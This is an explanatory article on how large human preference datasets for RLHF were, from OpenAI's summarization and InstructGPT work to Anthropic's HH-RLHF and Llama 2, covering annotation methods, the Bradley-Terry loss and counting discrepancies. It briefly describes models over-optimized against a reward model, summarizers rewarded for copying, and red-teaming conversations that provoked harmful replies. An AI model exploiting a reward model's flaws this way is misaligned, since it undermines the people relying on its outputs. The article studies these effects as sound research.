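# The size of human preference datasets, from OpenAI's summarization work to Llama 2

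## What is a human preference comparison, and how does training use it?

A human preference comparison is one person's judgment of which of two language model responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of AI assistants pay people for large numbers of these judgments and train their models on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's first such projects, from 2019 on, each used tens of thousands of comparisons. Anthropic reported about 160,000 in 2022, and Meta reported 1.4 million for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. After that, most developers gave few figures or none.

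### One comparison from start to finish

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and it includes a few of the comparisons involved. In one of them, the prompt is a post by a vet assistant whose dogs have fleas. Only one product, Comfortis, has worked, and the writer fears that it may harm the dogs. The same model produced two different summaries of this post, which is possible because a language model picks each word partly at random. Summary A wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas now resist, but it keeps the writer's wish for something harmless. Summary B is more accurate about Comfortis, which it describes as no long-term solution, but it leaves out the worry about harm.

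An annotator, a person paid to judge the summaries, then chose between them. OpenAI's annotators started by reading each summary without the post and writing down what they took it to mean, which exposed ambiguities. Then they compared both summaries against the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Their instructions gave most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, then to clarity and accuracy, and least to style. For the flea post, these criteria favor different summaries, and a reasonable person could choose either.

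Training uses the post, the two summaries, and a marker for the preferred one, but not the confidence rating. When two annotators judged the same pair, they agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority view of three annotators raised agreement with OpenAI's own researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team still collected only one judgment for most pairs because it wanted as many pairs as possible. Its 64,832 comparisons are therefore mostly single opinions, and a second annotator would have reversed a fair number of them.

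For chat assistants the procedure is much the same, but it repeats within a conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote a message, saw two responses, picked one and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The dataset in *Llama 2* (2023) also consists of "binary comparisons", in which Meta's annotators chose one of two outputs.

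Projects treat close calls differently. Anthropic let workers rate the strength of their preference, then dropped every comparison with the weakest rating and weighted the rest equally. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which used Atari games and simulated robots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded only the pairs that the annotator could not compare. A published count can therefore be smaller than the number of judgments the developer paid for.

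### The three stages and the human data behind each

The standard training process comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built it in three stages. They began with GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict the next word of internet text and often failed to do what users asked.

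The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Annotators write demonstrations, which are responses for the model to imitate, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar text. InstructGPT's training set for this stage had about 13,000 prompts.

The second stage, which is the one that uses comparisons, produces a reward model, or what Anthropic calls a preference model. Annotators judge responses written by models, and a second language model learns to predict their judgments. Its last layer, which would normally predict words, is replaced by one that outputs a single number, the response's score. InstructGPT's annotators worked through about 33,000 training prompts at this stage.

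In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model from the first stage writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels for this stage. The reward model takes the annotator's place, which makes the method practical, because reinforcement learning requires far more trials than people could judge. Stiennon and colleagues' model wrote a million summaries in training, about fifteen for every comparison they had collected.

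A stand-in can go wrong, however. When Stiennon and colleagues pushed a model hard toward high scores, its summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to what people preferred. To limit this they subtracted a penalty from the score:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The two π terms are the probabilities that the model being trained and the original SFT model assign to that response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for responses the SFT model would rarely write, which keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

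Not every project needs all three kinds of data. Bai and colleagues skipped the demonstrations and prepared their model with a technique they liken to simple prompting, so nearly all their human data is comparisons. The second and third stages can also repeat. Annotators then compare responses from the newly trained model (on-policy data), and each round adds comparisons to the total.

RLHF is now only one part of this phase of training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) places it alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The newer method needs no human comparisons because the reward comes from an automatic check, such as matching the model's answer to a mathematics problem against the known answer.

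### From choices to scores

Annotators supply choices and the third stage needs numbers. The bridge between them is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every item i a hidden strength p_i, a positive number, and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

As Lambert shows, writing each strength as an exponential, p_i = e^(r_i), turns this into a function of the difference between two scores:

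P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each prediction depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Training looks for the reward model that makes the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing, on average over the dataset, the quantity

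loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where x is the prompt, "chosen" is the response the annotator preferred, "rejected" is the other one, r is the reward model's score and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the reward model gives summary B of the flea post a score of 2 and summary A a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator prefers B. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose A, which the model gave only a 27% chance, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training then shifts the scores toward the annotator's choice, and the shift is larger when the annotator chose A. Training barely changes the scores of a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin. At a gap of 3, the predicted chance is 95% and the loss is only 0.05.

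Chess ratings work the same way, and Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward-model score with about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess. They also checked whether the predicted percentages matched crowdworkers' choices. The match was very good for a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the response it scored higher more often than it predicted.

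The formula's predictions are too close to certainty when the gap is large, because people misclick and misread even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. Under that assumption, a gap of 1 means a 71% chance instead of 73%, and the prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

### Why annotators choose instead of scoring or writing

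Annotators could also grade each response on a scale, but different people may give the same response different grades, and one person's grading may change from day to day. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though they report this from experience, not from an experiment. They did test how well a reward model learns from each kind of data, using a program in place of the human judge. Comparisons worked much better than exact scores on the simulated robots, probably because the scores varied so widely in size, but neither did consistently better on the Atari games. The case for comparisons therefore depends more on how people judge than on how reward models learn. For InstructGPT, OpenAI did collect a grade from 1 to 7 for each response, but it trained the reward model on annotators' rankings of the responses.

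The argument against having people write everything is that recognizing a good answer is far easier than producing one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert counts this among the main reasons the method works. In an extreme case, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Hardly anyone could demonstrate a backflip by controlling the robot's joints, but anyone can see which of two short clips looks more like one. The training needed only 900 such choices, made in less than an hour.

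Training on comparisons can also make a model better than the people it first imitated. In the Reddit project, annotators preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained on comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the human summaries, the figure was 43%. This is good evidence that comparisons add something, but it doesn't show whether making them is a better use of an annotator's time than writing summaries. The human summaries came from ordinary Reddit users, and the team could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality ones.

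Choosing can also be slow. Comparisons of robot and game clips took three to five seconds each, but the summary comparisons took thousands of hours in total, or about two minutes each even if "thousands" means only two thousand. Each choice carries little information, because it is a single yes or no and only relative. Lambert points out that the chosen response is better than the alternative shown, but both may be wrong. This presumably helps explain why developers want so many comparisons.

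### What the "size" of a dataset can mean

Developers have published the size of their preference datasets in several different units.

| Unit | What one of them is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A question or instruction for models to answer | About 33,000 in the reward-model training set of Ouyang and colleagues |
| Dialogue | A whole conversation, with a choice at each turn | About four comparisons per dialogue in Bai and colleagues |
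| Ranking | One annotator's ordering of several responses to one prompt | Four to nine responses per ranking in Ouyang and colleagues |
| Ranked pair | Two responses whose order follows from a ranking | 6 pairs from a ranking of four responses, 36 from a ranking of nine |
| Comparison | One judgment between two responses | 64,832 in Stiennon and colleagues |

Counts of ranked pairs are the easiest of these to misread because the pairs overlap heavily. OpenAI switched to rankings for InstructGPT to speed up collection, since an annotator who ranks K responses produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs. In a ranking of nine responses, however, the eight comparisons between neighbors determine the other 28 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate comparisons, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely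 and predicted new judgments less well. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and dividing the loss by the number of pairs, so that a ranking of nine responses weighed no more than a ranking of four. Thirty-six ranked pairs from one annotator and one prompt therefore provide much less information than 36 comparisons on different prompts, and a dataset can look several times larger or smaller depending on which unit its developer reports.

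## How many comparisons did OpenAI collect before InstructGPT?

In five OpenAI projects between 2017 and 2021, the number of human judgments used to train a model ranged from 700 for a simulated robot to about 65,000 for a summarizer of Reddit posts. These figures are hard to compare because a single judgment took a few seconds in one project and ten minutes in another, and because sources give three different sizes for one of the datasets.

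In the smallest project, from 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then asked them to compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of video clips. Eight simulated robotics tasks took 700 comparisons each. Because the clips lasted only one to two seconds, all the comparisons for an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours. Compared with earlier work in which people judged entire runs of a robot, the team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

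### Four-way choices and poor labels in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text, which takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. They trained a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued an excerpt from a book, and annotators picked the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two tasks, the model summarized news articles and Reddit posts.

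Annotators chose the best of four responses, not the better of two, so that the effort of reading the prompt went further. The reward model's formula extends the one for two responses. If r_0 to r_3 are the scores of the four responses, the probability that an annotator picks response b is

P(b) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_0) + e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3))

A four-way choice shows that the winner beats each of the other three, but not how those three rank against each other. It therefore carries more information than one comparison but less than three separate ones.

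For the style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough, and models trained on 10,000 or 20,000 did no better. Annotators preferred the 5,000-choice model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when judging happiness and 86% when judging descriptiveness. For summarization, OpenAI trained models on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels.

The figure of 60,000 needs adjusting before it is compared with later ones. It covers a single training run, and the team did runs of that size on both news and Reddit, so the project must have used at least 120,000 labels for summarization alone. But five annotators each answered 5% of the questions, and the count includes those repeats, so 60,000 labels cover only about 50,000 different questions. The count excludes test questions used for quality control and any labels that the labeling company discarded because an annotator's work was poor.

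That quality control did not work well. Scale AI, the company that supplied the annotators, mixed questions with known answers into the real ones and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Afterwards two of the researchers labeled a sample of the questions themselves. On Reddit posts, a researcher and an annotator chose the same summary 38% of the time, while two researchers did so 61% of the time. Picking at random would give 25%. (The paper's main text puts agreement between researchers and annotators at 46%, which its appendix reports as the agreement among annotators. Both figures are far below 61%.)

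The trained summarizers learned to copy from the source text. The model trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. Copying kept the summaries accurate in 26 of the 30 Reddit cases the researchers checked, compared with 8 of 30 for a model that had only imitated human-written summaries. But annotators also preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit, and preferred a post's first three sentences to its human-written summary 97% of the time. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Annotators could work quickly by checking little more than whether a sentence appeared in the original. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the annotators had been rewarding something other than the quality the researchers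 intended.

The pace of collection made careless labeling harder to catch. The team retrained the reward model 19 times during a run and kept at least 1,000 questions queued for annotators so that labels would keep up with the changing model. This seemed to matter for summaries. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, the team had often already trained on some of that person's labels. The researchers believed that data quality was what limited their results, and they decided to collect data in batches from then on.

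### Closer work with annotators on Reddit summaries

The 2020 summarization project took up that plan. Reddit users write "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read", to label the short summary they add to a long post. Stiennon and colleagues started with about three million such posts and kept 123,169. They chose forums that a general reader could follow and summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that length would not sway the judgments too much. About two thirds of the posts are about relationships. The team did not train on news articles because copying an article's opening sentences already works so well that a model would gain little from a more sophisticated method.

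The researchers first made many comparisons themselves and argued over their disagreements. Then they hired annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New annotators went through paid training, in which they sometimes immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and paid them by the hour, not by the comparison. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare annotators with one another. They also ran a chat room, held office hours, occasionally discussed disputed cases by video call, and dismissed the weakest performers.

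On a subset of the data that the researchers had labeled heavily, annotators agreed with them 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of 2019, because guessing gives 50% with two options and 25% with four. A rough correction is

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. For two researchers judging Reddit summaries, it gives 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. For a researcher and an annotator, it rises from 0.17 to 0.54. The task had apparently not become any easier for the researchers, but the annotators were now judging by something close to the researchers' standard. The subset flatters them a little. Over the whole training set the team estimated 73% agreement between annotators and researchers, or 0.46 after correction, with a range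 from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from haste or oversight, since researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison. Discussing tens of thousands of pairs was impractical, however. The team also tried discarding doubtful labels, but dropping low-confidence judgments made the reward model worse, and dropping annotators with poor agreement rates did not help.

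The models trained on this data beat the human-written summaries, this time without copying. Annotators preferred summaries from the larger of the two models, which had 6.7 billion parameters, to the posters' own about 70% of the time. The model's summaries tended to be longer, and correcting for length lowered the figure to about 65%. Annotators also graded summaries from 1 to 7, giving the top grade to 45% of this model's summaries and 23% of the human-written ones.

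### Three sizes for one dataset

The team collected the Reddit comparisons over several rounds, without a fixed plan for which models to sample from, and retrained the reward model on everything gathered so far. The label counts in the paper's appendix add up to 10,790 for the first reward model, 41,914 for the second, 47,145 for the third and 64,709 for the last. In about 44% of the final set, the Reddit poster had written one of the two summaries.

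The final sum is within 0.2% of the 64,832 comparisons that the paper reports releasing. OpenAI gives the same number in its release notes and separately lists further comparisons made for evaluation. Other papers give larger figures. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) puts the total at 92,000 comparisons, which roughly matches the training file. Baselight, a site with a copy of the release, lists 92,858 rows for training and another 86,086 for validation. Meta's table of datasets for Llama 2 gives 176,625.

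| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 64,709 | Labels used for the last reward model | Sum of the counts in Stiennon and colleagues |
| 64,832 | Comparisons in the released dataset, without evaluation data | Stiennon and colleagues; OpenAI |
| 92,858 | Rows in the released training file | Baselight |
| 178,944 | Rows in the training and validation files together | Sum of the counts in Baselight |
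| 176,625 | Meta's figure for the dataset | Meta's Llama 2 paper |

Meta's figure is only 1.3% below the total for the two files, so Meta appears to have counted both, perhaps after removing some rows. Others have merged the files too, and *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) does so to get a larger training set. The merged files are suitable for training a model because the validation rows are also human judgments. But many of those rows presumably come from OpenAI's tests of its models, and the merged total is about 2.7 times the number of comparisons OpenAI used to train its reward model.

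The gap of 28,000 between the paper and the training file is more puzzling. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) breaks the file down by the source of each summary, so each pairing can be checked against the paper. For the four most common pairings, all from the early rounds, the file has 41% to 47% more comparisons than the paper reports. The most common, human-written summaries against those of an early model, has 18,065 comparisons in the file and 12,779 in the paper. For some third-round pairings, the excess is only 7% to 9%. The file also has 5,614 comparisons between two summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human summaries, a pairing the paper doesn't list in its training data.

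Repeated judgments could explain part of the difference, if the file has a row for every annotator who judged a shared question and the paper counted each question once. The team also mentions cleaning the dataset between rounds, which may have removed comparisons that the release still contains. Both explanations are guesses. The better number for how much data OpenAI trained on is 64,832, because the separate counts for the last reward model support it. Anyone who trains on the released file without filtering it uses 92,858 comparisons.

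### How long comparisons and demonstrations take

The Reddit project could not show whether an annotator's time is better spent comparing summaries or writing them. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) timed both in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their model, a version of GPT-3, summarized passages of roughly 600 tokens, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Annotators judged or wrote summaries for only one step at a time. Otherwise, they would have needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it.

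For the opening passages of books, the team measured these times:

| Task | Reading the passage | Writing or comparing | Total per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| One comparison alone | 2.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Each of three comparisons on the same passage | 0.8 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

Collecting a single comparison instead of a demonstration saves less than 40% of the time, because the annotator has to read the passage either way. When an annotator makes three comparisons on one passage, they share the reading time, and each takes little more than a third as long as a demonstration. In practice the annotators were even faster, at 1.8 minutes per comparison, probably because they usually compared the same three summaries with each other, which left less to read and think about than six different summaries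 would. The team also tried collecting several demonstrations per passage, but stopped because one person's summaries of the same passage were too similar.

Comparing all three pairs from the same three summaries yields less information than three independent comparisons can. Three independent yes-or-no answers have eight possible outcomes, so they can carry up to 3 bits. Three summaries can be ranked in only six orders, so consistent answers about all three pairs carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. The comparisons in effect come from a ranking of three summaries, a small version of InstructGPT's rankings.

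Using a model with 6 billion parameters and only the opening passages, Wu and colleagues also found that 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons gave about the same quality as 10,000 demonstrations. At 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 per comparison, the mixture takes about 690 hours and the demonstrations alone about 1,080. With twice as much data, 10,000 of each gave clearly better summaries than 20,000 demonstrations, and collecting them takes about 1,380 hours rather than 2,170. This is striking because one comparison provides less than one bit of information, while a written summary potentially provides thousands. The results suggest that the first several thousand demonstrations were well worth collecting, and that comparisons became the better use of time once the model could already write a passable summary.

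The total number of comparisons used in the book project is less clear. The paper estimates that its annotators had enough time for about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons combined, so there were fewer comparisons than that.

### WebGPT's smaller and slower dataset

To train WebGPT, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected 21,548 comparisons, about a third as many as in the Reddit summary project. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, quoted passages from the pages it found and wrote answers with references. Most of its questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

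Each comparison took about ten minutes on average. The annotators read both answers with their references, and the full procedure had them rate how trustworthy the sources were and mark which claims the references supported. Most of these steps were optional 90% of the time. Training used only the final judgment of which answer was more useful overall, and the team merged "better" with "much better". At ten minutes each, the comparisons add up to about 3,600 hours. The smaller dataset may therefore have taken as much labor as the Reddit one, for which OpenAI gives no figure more exact than "thousands" of hours. Comparisons also saved less time over demonstrations than before, since answering a question with the browser took a person about 15 minutes.

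Fifty-six contractors did the work, 10 from Upwork and 46 from the labeling company Surge AI, and the five most active supplied about half of the data. Researchers and annotators agreed 74% of the time, and annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time, about the same as in the Reddit project. When WebGPT produced 64 answers and returned the one its reward model scored highest, annotators preferred that answer to one written by a human demonstrator 56% of the time.

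OpenAI collected 21,548 comparisons for this dataset. It trained its final reward models on about 16,000 of them and kept the other 5,500 or so for evaluation. It released 19,578, which were all those marked as suitable for training a reward model by the end of the project.

A later paper that starts from the released file can easily report fewer comparisons. Annotators could call two answers equally good, and Nakano and colleagues kept these ties, training the reward model to give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. Many training setups need a winner and a loser for every pair, so developers who use them have to drop the ties. Setting some comparisons aside for testing lowers the count again. These two steps probably explain most of the smaller figures, though the WebGPT paper does not report how many of its comparisons were ties.

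## How many comparisons lie behind InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF?

For InstructGPT, published in March 2022, OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for 33,207 prompts, which yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million ranked pairs. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), published that April, has about 162,000 comparisons. InstructGPT's dataset is therefore larger when counted by pairs but smaller when counted by prompts.

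### InstructGPT's prompts

Ouyang and colleagues give the size of their reward-model data in prompts, not comparisons:

| Who wrote the prompt | Training | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6,623 | 3,488 |
| Customers | 26,584 | 14,399 |
| Total | 33,207 | 17,887 |

OpenAI needed annotators to write prompts at first because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and others followed uses that people had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained a first InstructGPT on these prompts and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers then sent it the kind of instructions OpenAI wanted, and their prompts make up 80% of the reward model's training set. Annotators wrote 89% of the prompts in the set of demonstrations.

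The customer prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on what they typed. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, took no more than 200 prompts from any user, and filtered personal information out of the training set. Customers in the training set contributed 5.35 prompts each on average, which implies about 5,000 customers. The validation prompts came from about 500 customers, who averaged 28 each, and no customer appears in both sets. Nearly half of the customer prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. The median prompt in the training set was only 64 tokens long.

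### From prompts to ranked pairs

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. For each prompt, a contractor ranked K responses, where K ranged from 4 to 9. Most of the responses came from models that OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations. A ranking without ties yields K(K − 1)/2 ranked pairs, because the best response ranks above the K − 1 others, the second best ranks above the K − 2 below it, and so on.

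The total for the training set depends heavily on K:

| Responses per prompt (K) | Ranked pairs per prompt | Total if all 33,207 prompts had this K |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 199,242 |
| 5 | 10 | 332,070 |
| 6 | 15 | 498,105 |
| 7 | 21 | 697,347 |
| 8 | 28 | 929,796 |
| 9 | 36 | 1,195,452 |

Ouyang and colleagues do not say how often each value of K occurred, only that the number of ranked pairs is "an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts". Taken literally, that means ten pairs per prompt, or about 332,000 pairs, but people use the phrase loosely, so it could also mean 20 pairs per prompt. If all six values of K were equally common, the average would be 19.3 pairs per prompt and the total about 642,000.

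Ties lower all of these figures. In the labeling interface, OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark responses of similar quality as tied, and it dropped the tied pairs from training. A ranking of four responses with two tied yields five pairs instead of six. Ties could bring the true total below 199,242, but only if nearly all the rankings were short. "Several hundred thousand" is about as precise as the published information allows.

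Including the validation prompts would add another 54% to the number of comparisons, assuming the same average K. Annotators ranked responses to those prompts too, but OpenAI used those rankings to check the reward model, not to train it.

### Why shuffled pairs caused overfitting

Shuffling the pairs made the reward model overfit because the pairs from one ranking reuse the same few responses. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so a single pass could adjust the model to that response eight separate times. The effect was similar to going through the data eight times, and even a few passes were enough for InstructGPT's reward model to start memorizing its training examples.

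Grouping the pairs by prompt worked because the reward model scores each response once and uses that score in every pair that includes the response. All the pairs contribute to the same model update, so no response reappears later in that pass over the data. The model predicted the validation rankings much better, and training took less computation because, for a prompt with nine responses, the model processed each one once instead of eight times.

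OpenAI updated the reward model once for every 64 prompts, which could include up to 2,304 pairs. One pass over the 33,207 prompts therefore took about 520 updates, however many pairs the rankings contained.

### The parts of HH-RLHF

For the helpfulness data, Anthropic's crowdworkers asked the model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior, which is known as red-teaming, and chose the *more* harmful response so that they could follow a harmful line of conversation as far as it would go. When a model is trained on this harmlessness data, the response they didn't choose counts as the better one.

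Bai and colleagues divide the data by the kind of model that wrote the responses:

| Part | Helpfulness | Red-teaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 | 86,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 54,000 |
| Online | 22,000 | 0 | 22,000 |
| All | 118,000 | 44,000 | 162,000 |

The responses in the base part came from the only model available at the start, a 52-billion-parameter language model that had not yet been trained on any comparisons. Anthropic trained a preference model on workers' comparisons of these responses and used it for rejection sampling. The original model wrote several candidates for each response, usually 16, and the preference model selected the best. This raised the quality of the responses that workers compared but made replies slower. When workers pointed out the delay, Anthropic increased their pay.

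To get comparisons between better responses, Anthropic collected the online part from models trained with RLHF, which it replaced with newer versions about once a week. Collection lasted about five weeks and averaged roughly 4,400 comparisons a week.

A typical conversation contained about four comparisons, so the 162,000 comparisons correspond to roughly 40,000 conversations. They include comparisons that Anthropic collected to measure its models against one another and then also used for training. Anthropic doesn't report how many judgments it dropped because the worker's preference was too weak, so the number it paid for is unknown.

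### A few prolific workers and 63% agreement

Anthropic recruited crowdworkers in the United States who held the "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Early on, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of only these workers' conversations and kept the people who wrote varied and sophisticated ones, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They later hired through Upwork too, so the share of the full dataset that came from those 20 people is unclear. Mechanical Turk workers as a whole produced about 80% of the final data.

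Anthropic also gave workers little guidance on what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It hoped that a large and diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. OpenAI had screened its InstructGPT annotators more carefully. It tested whether applicants ranked responses as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, and whether they could recognize sensitive content and respond well to sensitive prompts.

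When Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Correcting for guessing, as above for the Reddit summaries, gives 0.26, compared with 0.46 between researchers and annotators across the Reddit training set. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, or 0.45 after correction, but with one another rather than with researchers.

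The 63% agreement rate comes from 320 comparisons, so chance alone could move it by about five points in either direction. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model predicted workers' choices several points less accurately on it than on the full test set. The lack of screening may not be the main cause of the low agreement. OpenAI hired a second group of annotators without a screening test to evaluate InstructGPT, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group did. Open-ended conversations may leave more room for disagreement.

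The largest preference model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is possible because a model trained on many people's choices can average out some of their individual mistakes, but it can't correct mistakes that the workers shared. For example, the workers weren't expected to check facts, and they often preferred responses with broken web links.

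The red-teaming comparisons have a different problem. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined about 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness data, in each case with the response that counts as the better one. They put them into three categories:

- In 43.7%, the preferred response was still harmful, and the alternative was presumably worse.
- In 44.5%, it was harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense.
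- In 11.8%, the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.

Sorting conversations into these categories is partly subjective. When the team labeled 400 conversations a second time, agreement was moderate (0.50 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance), although the overall proportions hardly changed. The general finding still fits Bai and colleagues' observation that the data rarely shows how a model should handle a harmful request later in a conversation, because workers always continued from the more harmful response. Most of the roughly 44,000 red-teaming comparisons therefore show only which of two poor responses is less bad.

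### Why other papers give different totals

Anthropic released the dataset, so anyone can count it. Chehbouni and colleagues list 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing, or 169,352 together. Their figures also show how the release relates to the original paper:

| | Original paper | Released for training | Released for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 118,000 | 118,263 | 6,240 |
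| Harmlessness | 44,000 | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| Total | 162,000 | 160,800 | 8,552 |

The paper's helpfulness count almost exactly matches the training file. Its harmlessness count is about 1,500 higher than the file's, but would roughly match without the 2,000 red-teaming comparisons from rejection sampling. Most likely, the paper's counts cover only training data and the release omits those 2,000 comparisons. In that case, Anthropic had about 170,000 usable comparisons, including those it set aside for testing.

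Papers that put the size of HH-RLHF at about 160,000 comparisons count only the training file, while those that say about 170,000 count the training and test files together. *RLTHF* (2025), for example, gives 161,000 training samples, and *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) lists 161,000 for training and 8,550 for testing.

Much smaller figures usually come from using only the base part. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the dataset as 42,000 harmlessness and 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, which are exactly the base figures. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports a little over 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples for each of the two kinds, which also fits the base part. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports even fewer, 70,781 training samples, after removing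 any longer than 512 tokens. That limit can hardly explain the whole difference. Only 34,873 helpfulness samples remain, less than a third of the released number, yet the average helpfulness conversation in the release is only about 250 tokens long, including the preferred response. The samples probably came from the base part too, and the length limit then removed about a fifth of it.

Some papers also change the unit. *Adversarial DPO* (2024) refers to "over 160k dialogues", about four times the real number of conversations. The mistake is easy to make because each row contains the conversation so far and the two responses, so it looks like a separate dialogue. *UC-MOA* (2025) counts approximately 160,000 prompts, which is defensible if a prompt means everything before the two responses, since each comparison then has its own prompt. But a reader who compares that figure with InstructGPT's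 33,207 prompts would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's annotators did five times as much work, because OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine responses for each prompt.

### Ranking customers' prompts or choosing in a live conversation

OpenAI's design gets more pairs out of each prompt, but ranking nine responses is a lot of work. Before ranking them, InstructGPT's annotators also graded each response separately and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. Anthropic's workers had only two responses to read at a time, but they also had to write the next message and wait for the model's reply.

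The prompts also differ. InstructGPT's came mostly from thousands of customers, so they reflect what people wanted from the product at the time. The annotators had to guess what those customers meant, and OpenAI told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Anthropic's annotators wrote the requests themselves and knew what they were for, but the topics depended on the interests of a fairly small group of workers. Anthropic's data also covers long exchanges much better because every comparison belongs to a conversation, while chat made up only 8.4% of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data.

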